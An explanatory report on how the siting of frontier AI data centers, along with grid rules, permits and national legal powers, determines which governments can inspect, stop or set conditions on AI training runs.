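# How the location of frontier AI data centers shapes which governments can oversee training runs

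## Training runs, data centers and the governments with a claim on them

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers produce them through training runs, which are computations that occupy thousands of specialized chips in data centers for weeks or months. The state where a data center is located, called its host, can apply its own law to the site, but other governments often have a claim as well. The company that runs the data center may have its headquarters abroad, the company training the model may be based in a third country, and the chips may have been exported under a licence whose conditions still bind the buyer. Governments worried about what advanced models can do want oversight of training runs, meaning the ability to see what a developer is doing, set conditions on it, or stop it.

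### What a training run needs

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Training starts from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the chips pass batches of text through the model, compute how far its predictions of each next fragment were from the real text, and shift the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the software adjusts the weights according to the results. Developers usually measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Frontier runs take on the order of 10^26 FLOP.

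Thousands of chips share the work on each batch and have to pool their adjustments before starting the next one. A slow link delays them all, so developers generally keep the chips close together on very fast networks. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run in progress. If hardware fails, training resumes from the last checkpoint. It can also resume in another building or country if someone there has the checkpoint and enough chips.

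A run also needs a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Large sites therefore have rows of chillers or cooling towers outside, which makes them hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the AI industry, finds data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. It estimates a site's power from the number and size of its fans, then checks the result against permits and company statements. By its own analysis, 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

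Staff are the least tied to the place. Technicians must be on site to replace failed parts and keep the power and cooling going, but engineers can launch and monitor a run over a network from another continent. Training also depends far less on location than answering chatbot queries does, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out. Chatbot users notice delay, so companies like to answer queries from nearby. Where the big sites go depends more on electricity and permits.

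### Owner, operator, tenant and developer

A training run can involve up to four types of party. The owner holds title to the buildings or the chips, which sometimes belong to different companies. The operator runs the facility day to day. A tenant rents space or computing capacity in the facility and may rent it out to others. The developer trains the model.

Google fills all four roles at many of its own sites. OpenAI and Anthropic instead rent most of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the data center company Crusoe built the campus, Oracle provides the computing and OpenAI is the customer. These arrangements can change quickly. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all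 of Colossus 1 and part of the neighboring Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

This matters when a government wants to give orders about a training run. The data center's operator can cut the power but may have no access to the model and know little about what the chips are computing. The developer can explain the run but may have no employees in the country.

### Governing AI through its hardware

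Using control of chips and data centers to govern AI is called compute governance, "compute" being the field's word for computing power. The standard statement of the idea is by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* credits T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to see its importance. The paper starts by comparing the things a developer needs. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects that a seller or a government can deny to particular users, and officials can count them and work out how much computing they do. A large cluster of chips is detectable because of its size and power draw. A handful of companies dominate key steps in making chips, so there are few points to watch.

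Sastry and colleagues conclude from this that governments could see who is developing what, influence how computing is allocated among developers and countries, and enforce rules against dangerous projects. The measures they consider include requiring cloud companies to report large training runs, creating an international registry of AI chips, and using technical locks that would let a risky run proceed only if several parties agreed. They disagree about which of these would be desirable. They also name weaknesses in the whole approach, including that better algorithms and hardware reduce the resources needed for a given capability, and that controls give developers a reason to evade them.

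All of these measures presuppose a government that can reach the chips, or the people who own and use them.

### Grounds of authority and kinds of power

International lawyers recognize several grounds on which a state may claim authority over conduct. Three of them matter most for training runs:

- **Territory.** A state has authority over property and conduct on its soil, whoever the people involved are.
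- **Nationality.** A state has authority over its own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad.
- **Effects.** A state may claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Competition authorities have long used this ground against foreign cartels that raise domestic prices. It is the most contested of the three.

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center in Norway and rents it to a French developer, who trains a model there and sells it in Japan. Norway can claim authority because the data center is on its territory, the United States and France because of the nationality of the operator and the developer, and Japan because of the model's effects there. These claims are not exclusive, so all four governments could in principle pass laws about the same training run.

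Even where a state is free to make laws about what happens on another state's territory, it may not enforce them there without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. In the example, only Norwegian officials can enter the building uninvited. American officials can order the operator's executives in the United States to shut the site down and can punish them there if they refuse. This may work just as well, but it depends on the company to carry out the order.

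Legal grounds for oversight do not guarantee practical control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared where AI supply-chain companies are headquartered with where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of the work establishes government control by itself.

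It helps to separate three powers, since a government may have one without the others.

The power to inspect lets a government find out what the chips are doing by entering the site, demanding records or questioning staff. The power to stop lets it end a run by ordering the operator to shut down, cutting the electricity or seizing equipment, although stopping the chips at one site may not be enough if the operator can resume from a checkpoint elsewhere. The power to control exports applies to both chips entering a site and weights leaving it. The same licence requirement is much easier to enforce on chips, which pass through customs, than on weights, which are files that can be sent over a network.

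A government that can halt a training run or withhold the next shipment of chips can use that power to set conditions. The host government starts from a strong legal position. Governments may have lawful authority to compel companies on their territory to disclose data or alter operations, as Brookings notes, and even close American allies have legal systems that do not always serve US interests.

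### Where the computing is

Very few countries host much of the world's AI computing capacity. Using customs records and domestic production data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of this capacity has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and roughly 18% in all other countries combined. The American share is rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put it at 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger, at about 18%, when measured by number of chips instead of computing capacity, because Chinese companies rely more on less powerful chips.

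The largest individual sites are also American. Epoch AI ranked these five highest by power at the end of November 2026. The figures show each site's IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone, and its computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Site | Owner | State | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
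| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia | 636 | 769,000 |

Lists like this go out of date quickly. Three days earlier, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, and the fifth-largest site, DayOne Nusajaya in the Malaysian state of Johor (473 MW), was outside the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. China's sites are smaller; Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

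These site counts are incomplete, and the gaps are unlikely to be random. In September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of world AI compute. By December 3 Epoch had raised the estimate to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments tend to publish permits, and sites under 100 MW can go unnoticed in any country. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that only three of the 60 or so sites then in the database were in China. That number is weak evidence of how many sites China has. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working with earlier Epoch data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The national shares come from trade and production data, so they do not depend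 on finding the buildings, but smuggling makes them less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illicitly by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

A more serious limitation for oversight is that nobody can tell from these figures which sites developers use for training. The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' queries, and a satellite image looks much the same in each case. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes does not know who uses the site or how much of it they use, because rental deals are often secret. Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to uses other than frontier development, such as the recommender systems that rank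 posts and advertisements. A country's share of the chips is therefore a poor guide to its share of frontier training runs. Users can also be in a different country from the chips. For instance, Chinese customers who rent computing abroad do not show up in Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, which count only hardware that entered China.

### How much of a site one run takes

Some arithmetic suggests that a site much smaller than Colossus 2 is enough for a frontier training run. If a run needed a site that large, only a few governments could ever host one.

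Take a data center with 200 MW of IT power. That is a medium-sized site: the 99 in Epoch's database at the end of November average about 160 MW. Allow 1.4 kW for each H100, which covers the chip and its share of the servers and networking around it, and the site holds about 140,000 chips. At 16-bit precision, a common number format in training, an H100 can perform at most about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Real runs fall well short of the maximum because chips wait for data and for each other, so assume 40% utilization. The site then delivers

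140,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 1.8 million seconds, or three weeks. With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use, an H100 is twice as fast, and the same run would take about ten days at the same utilization. At Epoch's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, such a site costs around $7.6 billion. Colossus 2, on the 16-bit assumptions, would need two days.

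Until recently it was unclear how 10^26 FLOP compared with the compute leading developers use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, partly answered this on December 4, 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter.

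One medium-sized site can therefore hold a whole training run of a kind that produced leading models in 2026, so considerably more countries could host one. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If 18% went to countries other than the United States and China, those countries had enough chips for about two dozen sites like the one in the example, although they have spread them over many sites and uses.

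"Most" allows for exceptions, and those may be the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and guesses that the company's next large pretraining run will take around 1.5 × 10^27. These are an outsider's guesses, and he has just lowered his estimate for some smaller Claude models. On his numbers, the 200 MW site would need about nine weeks to train Fable 5.0 and more than ten months to train the new model, which Colossus 2 could train in about a month. The very largest runs would then still tend to go to the few giant sites, nearly all of them American.

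That advantage may not last for any given level of capability. Nesov estimates that training methods new in 2026 need only about a third as much computing for the same result. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with roughly 10^26 FLOP. backslashN is pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because developers may soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

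## How electricity and permits decide where sites are built, and what local authorities gain

Many countries have room for a 200 MW data center, but few can supply one with electricity quickly. Time to power, the wait between starting a project and having electricity for it, now matters more to companies than almost anything else about a location. Utilities, grid operators, environmental agencies and local councils each control part of that wait, so they influence where training happens and might in principle use that control to influence what developers train.

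### From load request to energization

A project starts with a load request, in which the company tells the local utility how much power it wants, where and by when. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (Senate Bill 6), passed in 2025, sets rules for this stage. A customer asking for more than 75 MW at one site must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it has a right to use the land, and commit money toward the transmission lines it will need. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that might lead it to drop this one.

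That disclosure rule was adopted because companies often file several requests for a single data center, then build wherever they can get power first. The Texas queue stood at 474 GW in August 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). That is more than a third of U.S. generating capacity, so much of it must be speculative. Industry insiders cited in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), say that two-thirds of data center requests disappear once developers have to pay.

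The next step is the grid study, in which engineers simulate the network with the new load added, including what would happen if a line or a power plant failed, to work out which lines and substations need upgrading. Each project changes the results for those behind it, so requests wait in a queue. In June 2026 ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, began studying requests in groups, starting with one it calls Batch Zero. It expects to open applications for the next group in the summer of 2027 and to publish a transmission plan for Batch Zero that fall, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. A project that misses a batch can wait a year before anyone studies it.

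The upgrades then depend on scarce equipment. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America on average, and sometimes five.

Developers can seek permits while the grid study is under way. A city or county usually decides whether the land can be used for a data center, and a state or local environmental agency decides whether generators there may emit pollution. The speed varies widely. Stargate Abilene received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. At Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, construction and air permitting happened at the same time, and nearly 500 MW was online within eighteen months. In Mumbai, the data center company Colt took six years from buying the land to starting up a 100 MW site.

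The last step is energization, when the utility connects the site and the first chips start running. Large sites usually do this in phases, so a developer may be training in one building while crews are still putting up the next.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out which obstacles matter most to investors. It compares a hypothetical 100 MW data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips across ten countries: the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Finland. For each country, the model subtracts twelve years of spending on chips, construction, power, staff and taxes from what the owner could earn by renting out the chips. It discounts future money at 6% a year after inflation, the researchers' estimate of a large technology company's cost of capital.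 Including the business's remaining value after twelve years, the US site has an estimated net present value of about $10 billion.

The researchers then changed one input at a time. These are some of the resulting losses for the US site:

| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| 12-month delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| 6-month delay | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
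| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| 3-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
| Owner can no longer deduct equipment costs upfront | 61 |

Differences in land, labor and construction costs have little effect on where sites are built, because computing equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere. Building is much cheaper in India than in the United States, but India still ranks lower because projects there take longer.

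The ranking largely follows the timelines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, where officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, compared with 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first, 3.5% above the United States, and Germany ranks last. A one-year delay would also put the United States behind Finland, Canada and India, so those three must be within about 5.5% of it.

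On these figures, each month of delay reduces the value of a 100 MW site by roughly $45 million. Most costs grow with capacity, so the loss for a 1 GW site would be about $450 million a month. An authority that can save a company several months can therefore ask for a lot in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend fast-track approval for projects that meet a government's criteria on clean energy, grid upgrades and local economic benefits.

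### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The cost of delay follows almost directly from the discount rate. Moving every payment and receipt back a year at 6% reduces their present value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%. On $10 billion, that is about $570 million, close to the model's $543 million. At a 10% cost of capital, which is more realistic for a company that relies on debt, the loss would be about 9% of the project's value.

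The $10 billion estimate is less certain than the 6%. It is based on the assumptions that a GB200 chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that customers use the chips 70% of the time, and that the business is worth eight times its annual earnings at the end. The researchers calculate that 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds for lower revenue, revenue 11% below forecast would cut the value by about 19%. A year's delay would then cost no more than doubling electricity prices would.

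Differences in electricity prices between countries also matter more than the table suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention in a note that industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the US. In their model the loss grows in proportion to the price, so tripling the US price would cost around $880 million, as much as an 18-month delay. The typical British project is only ten months slower than the American one, so for a company comparing the two countries, the price of power may matter more than the wait.

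The ranking of the top countries is even less certain. The American figure of 24 months is the average of 18 months for sites with their own generators and 30 for sites that wait for the grid. Data from Epoch AI gave averages of 13 and 25 months, and the researchers added five months to each out of caution. That adjustment is larger than the two-month gap between the United States and the UAE. The Emirati figure is based largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, and predates the war with Iran. If the war delays projects by six months and raises construction and insurance costs moderately, the UAE falls 1.7% behind the United States. In the researchers' scenario for a long war, it drops to sixth place.

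The researchers also assume in their model that a chip earns the same revenue everywhere. When they checked cloud prices, they found that prices in most of the countries were within 10% of each other, but a 10% difference in revenue would outweigh a year's delay. Such differences matter less for training, since a developer training its own AI model gets the same product wherever the chips are.

Delay may cost a frontier developer more than $543 million. That estimate is based on the owner buying the chips later if the site is late. If the chips have already arrived and are sitting in a warehouse, the owner initially forgoes nearly $200 million a month in rent. The estimate also excludes what a developer gains over its competitors by training a better model sooner.

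So there is good reason to believe that delay is very expensive, but much less reason to trust any exact ranking. The model also barely covers a county's power to refuse a project, because its timelines leave out the initial work of getting land permits.

### Why training can move more easily than serving users

No users are waiting for answers during training, so a data center's distance from users matters only when a company is serving a model to them. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip to a data center 10,000 km away takes at least a tenth of a second.

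A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters if the model takes several seconds to write its answer, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that such a delay is not a significant factor in most AI use today. They expect it to matter more as live translation, industrial robots and self-driving cars come to rely on distant data centers. Privacy and data sovereignty laws already tie some services to particular countries by requiring companies to process certain data there. Training has fewer such ties, although copyright law may make it difficult in some places.

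A local authority is limited in what it can get by being strict, because a company that only wants to train a model can go to whichever place offers enough power soonest. A company that needs to serve hospitals in Germany, by contrast, may have to accept German conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the American data center build-out as jurisdictional arbitrage, in which developers avoid obstacles by choosing friendly states, often far from big cities.

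### What grid authorities can demand

The grid operator can interrupt a site once it is running, and Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT unusually explicit powers to do so. In an emergency, after using nearly all the reserves available on the market, ERCOT can have the utility order large customers with substantial backup generators to run them or reduce consumption. For most large sites connected after 2025, the utility must also have equipment in place to cut their load when it is disconnecting customers to keep the grid from failing. The Public Utility Commission of Texas can approve, reject or impose conditions on a new data center's plan to take power directly from an existing power plant next door.

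The commission decided the first major case of this kind in July 2026. It concerned a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County and two data centers of about 260 MW each, which the company Crusoe was developing. The commission had already required the first data center to shut down in emergencies. The developers argued that the second should not have to, since together the two would then give up twice what the wind farm could produce. According to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, by the law firm White & Case, they lost because if only the first data center shut down, the second would absorb the wind power and none of it would reach the public grid.

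The second data center must therefore be able to disconnect completely within 30 minutes, without compensation. ERCOT should give an hour's notice "when practicable". Crusoe objected that such a fast shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission replied, in effect, that the company had accepted this commercial risk in exchange for a quicker connection.

If the computers stopped, a developer training there would have to restart from its last checkpoint. But the order only requires the site to leave the grid, and a site with enough generators can do that and keep computing. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that "this architecture now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to run without the grid for a meaningful time, and cautioned that this was an untested assumption.

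The law also limits what the commission can use these powers for. The conditions it sets on shared power plants must be necessary to keep the system reliable, and it can issue emergency orders only when there is an actual or expected shortage of power. The statute would not let it disconnect a site for training a dangerous model. Some of the commission's rules are meant to keep data centers running. When the voltage dips, many of them may switch to backup power at the same moment, and the sudden loss of demand can destabilize the grid. In July 2026, the commission adopted standards to prevent such cascading outages (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*).

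It has been more lenient about the terms for connecting. The rules it adopted in September for large new loads dropped a non-refundable connection fee from its March proposal and gave projects longer to start drawing power, DiGangi reported.

Federal rules cover most of the rest of the country. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, and on June 18, 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, which do not include ERCOT, to justify or reform their rules for large loads. FERC listed five subjects:

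- how grid operators study requests for transmission service
- who pays for new lines
- how data centers can share a site with power plants
- what service to offer customers that can reduce their demand
- how to study new power plants built near large loads

The orders did not themselves change any grid operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). The grid operators replied in November. PJM, whose grid serves all or part of thirteen states, including Virginia and Ohio, proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

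Federal and state regulators split authority over a data center's electricity. PJM had also wanted to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

### On-site power and air permits

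Companies that cannot wait for the grid build their own power plants, usually gas turbines or engines. This is called behind-the-meter generation because the electricity does not pass through the utility's meter. Colossus in Memphis has used about 460 MW of gas turbines, and developers of some 30% of planned US data centers expect to use on-site power, according to figures in the Carnegie study. The study suggests that without this option American timelines would look more like Germany's.

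On-site power usually costs more than grid power, and the site needs spare generators in case some fail. Large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Supplying several gigawatts this way would be difficult. Most operators therefore treat turbines as a temporary source of power until they can connect to the grid.

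The grid operator has less leverage over a site while the site runs on bridge power. The operator can still delay the eventual connection, but a delay matters less if the chips are already running. A data center with no grid connection needs no grid study, and ERCOT cannot disconnect it. The Armstrong County project combines both arrangements, since the wider site also includes 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction. White & Case expects the 30-minute rule could encourage more developers to build fully separate systems.

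Data centers that generate power on site are subject to oversight by air pollution regulators. Under the US Clean Air Act, a large new source of pollution generally needs a permit before construction begins, usually from a state or local agency. The agency can limit emissions and operating hours, require monitoring, and inspect the equipment and its records.

xAI's turbines in Memphis were an early test. The company started running them in 2024 without air permits, and by the spring of 2025 environmental lawyers had counted 35 at the site in aerial photographs. The county health department regarded them as temporary equipment that needed no permit during its first year. In July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

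For Colossus 2, the company put turbines in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi. State regulators also treated trailer-mounted turbines as temporary and exempt, and in March 2026 they approved a permit for 41 permanent ones. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, began legal action under the Clean Air Act over the turbines in both places.

If each month of delay costs tens of millions of dollars per 100 MW, a developer has a strong reason to start its turbines before settling the air permit. In both disputes, regulators accepted this. A stricter agency, or a court, could have stopped the turbines and much of the computing they powered.

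Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its turbines are in Southaven, where Mississippi issues the permits. The Mississippi agency can switch off much of the site's electricity but has no authority over the building where the chips are. Even in Memphis, the county's air permit applies to the turbines and whoever runs them, so it gives the county no authority over Anthropic, which now rents Colossus 1.

### Moratoria and ballot measures

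A government can also refuse new sites. Texas, one of the easiest places to build, came close in 2026. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection queue and paused new connections until it was complete. Each project had to report its funding, power source, water use, plans for dealing with the local community, ownership and controlling interests. According to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026), projects that failed to disclose this information could lose access to the grid. However, White & Case noted that the governor's letter did not change policy or impose new burdens on projects beyond requesting information.

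The question about ownership is the closest any of these authorities came to AI oversight. Texas could learn from the answer, for instance, that a foreign government controls a site. The audit included no questions about who would rent the chips or what the chips would compute.

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $30 million per 100 MW, far below the $178 million that Carnegie's model gives for a three-month delay. One likely reason is that many projects in the queue were years from operation, so a pause of a few months would delay them by less. By November 18, state environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).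 ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*).

In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, DCD reported. The county has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills that would block new development, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the national moratorium is unlikely to take effect.

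On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that opponents of data centers complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

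These votes can decide where the next generation of models is trained. They affect current models much less, because a moratorium on new applications leaves existing sites running. A single county's refusal sends the project to another county. If enough places refuse, developers may look abroad, and votes about water or electricity bills could change which country hosts a training run. The voters would gain no oversight of that run, and the United States would lose its territorial authority over it.

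### AI conditions on federal land

None of these bodies has a mandate that covers AI models. They can delay a site, make it more expensive or interrupt its power, but they do so to keep the grid reliable, control pollution or manage land use. American agencies have only the powers that legislatures give them, so a utility commission or air regulator that demanded safety tests in return for a permit would probably lose in court. A legislature could add such a condition to the law. A government that owns the land has more freedom, because it can write conditions into the lease.

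In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. Lessees would have to pay the full cost of building and running the sites, supply enough new clean power to match their consumption, and follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The order also provided for evaluations of the national security implications of AI models developed on the sites.

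This last condition concerned the models themselves. A developer would have accepted it by contract in exchange for land and faster federal approvals, so the government would not have needed a general AI safety law. But it applied only to developers that chose federal land, and one that disliked it could have leased a private site in Texas. The number that accepted would have depended largely on how many months the federal sites saved them.

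On July 23, 2025, President Trump revoked the earlier order offering federal land for AI data centers, before any company had built one under it. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, still offers federal land, including military land, but aims to speed up construction. It simplifies environmental reviews and has no provision for evaluating models. The Department of Energy then chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked applicants to pay for building, operating and eventually dismantling the data centers, and to arrange their own grid connections. As landlord, the department could still negotiate access to information about training runs in individual leases, but the president's order no longer directs it to do so.

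## What a host government can legally do to a data center

National governments can do far more to a data center than a grid operator or an air regulator can. Their powers range from asking the operator for records to permanently taking the site from its owner. Most of these powers come from laws on cybersecurity, crime, emergencies or property. To use one on a training run, a government would have to show that a law written for another purpose covered the run.

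### Demanding records

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers that draw at least 500 kW to report their energy and water use, but compliance is low, according to *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* by the law firm A&O Shearman. These figures can indicate how heavily a site is being used, but not what its chips are computing.

Britain's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would create a much broader power by bringing data centers under the rules that already cover hospitals, water companies and power grids, with the communications regulator Ofcom in charge. The rules would apply from 1 MW of IT power, or 10 MW for a data center that serves only its owner, so they would cover any British site big enough for a frontier run.

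The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even once the bill is law, its parts on data centers will take effect only when ministers make further regulations, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

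Under the bill as introduced, a regulator could demand any information it reasonably needs from the operator or anyone else likely to have it. It could send the demand to a company outside the UK, ask for documents stored abroad, and require the company to create records it would not otherwise keep. Ofcom could therefore ask a French developer that rents chips near London for the logs of a training run, but only if it needed them for its work under the cybersecurity rules. It could more easily justify asking how well the developer protects its weights than asking what the model can do.

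British regulators could also pass what they learned to foreign counterparts. In October 2026 the government promised to limit such sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The United States belongs to the Five Eyes, so an American agency could learn about an American developer's training run from British officials.

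### Entering and searching the site

Britain's existing cybersecurity regulations let regulators inspect companies to check that they are meeting their security duties, and the bill would give Ofcom this power over data centers. It would also give ministers a stronger inspection power, which they could use only to check whether a company had obeyed a security order. Inspectors using this stronger power could enter premises at any reasonable time, interview anyone, test the security of the systems, and copy documents or take equipment away. They could demand documents stored abroad but could not enter premises there.

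Police have searched data centers and seized servers in criminal investigations. In September 2019, German officers raided the CyberBunker, a data center in a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach, and seized hundreds of servers that had hosted drug markets and other criminal sites. A court convicted the bunker's operators in 2021. In 2006, Swedish police looking for the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay also took the servers of unrelated customers in the same data center. Such searches require a suspected crime, and training a powerful model is not in itself a crime in Germany or Sweden.

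### Compelling disclosure of data

Governments can also demand the data that customers keep on the machines. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets authorities require a person to decrypt data or hand over the key. Anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in a national security case. The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, so more than one government may demand the same files.

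A&O Shearman counts more than 100 countries that now require companies to store some data within their borders, which makes it easier for a government to enforce a later demand for the data. The most far-reaching case involving a large foreign company is in China, where a state-owned firm in Guizhou has stored the iCloud data of Apple's Chinese customers since 2018. Apple also keeps the encryption keys for that data in China. Chinese authorities can therefore direct their demands to companies and equipment in the country.

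These cases concern messages, photos and backups. The same legal powers might apply to model weights, but a developer that objected could train its next model in another country. Apple, by contrast, could not serve its Chinese customers without accepting Chinese law.

### Giving security orders

The most important new power in the British bill is the direction, a minister's order to do or stop doing something. A direction could forbid the operator to use certain equipment, or require the operator to disable or remove it. The minister could keep the direction secret from the public and from Parliament on national security grounds. A direction would take precedence over any other regulation it conflicted with.

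British ministers do not yet have the power to direct data centers. The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* gives the example of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had positioned themselves inside American water and energy networks. If the same happened in Britain today, ministers could not order the affected companies to act.

A minister could issue an order only if an actual or threatened compromise of a computer system created a risk to national security, and only if the order was necessary and proportionate. Hackers stealing a frontier model's weights would probably meet the first condition, and a model breaking into the operator's own systems during training might too. Deliberately training a model with dangerous abilities, on systems that worked as intended, probably would not. The company could ask a court to review the order.

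The fines are a weaker deterrent than they appear. A company that kept defying a direction could owe up to £100,000 a day, about 2% of what the chips in a 100 MW site initially earn, which Carnegie figures put at more than $6 million a day. The overall limit is £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater. But 10% of a year's turnover is only about five weeks of revenue, and the government intends to base fines normally on the turnover of the company that received the order, excluding the rest of its group. An injunction is a stronger tool for the minister because executives who disobey a court can go to prison.

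Other governments are extending similar powers. In August 2026, British ministers suggested a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). The European Commission had proposed a comparable ban in January 2026, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to A&O Shearman.

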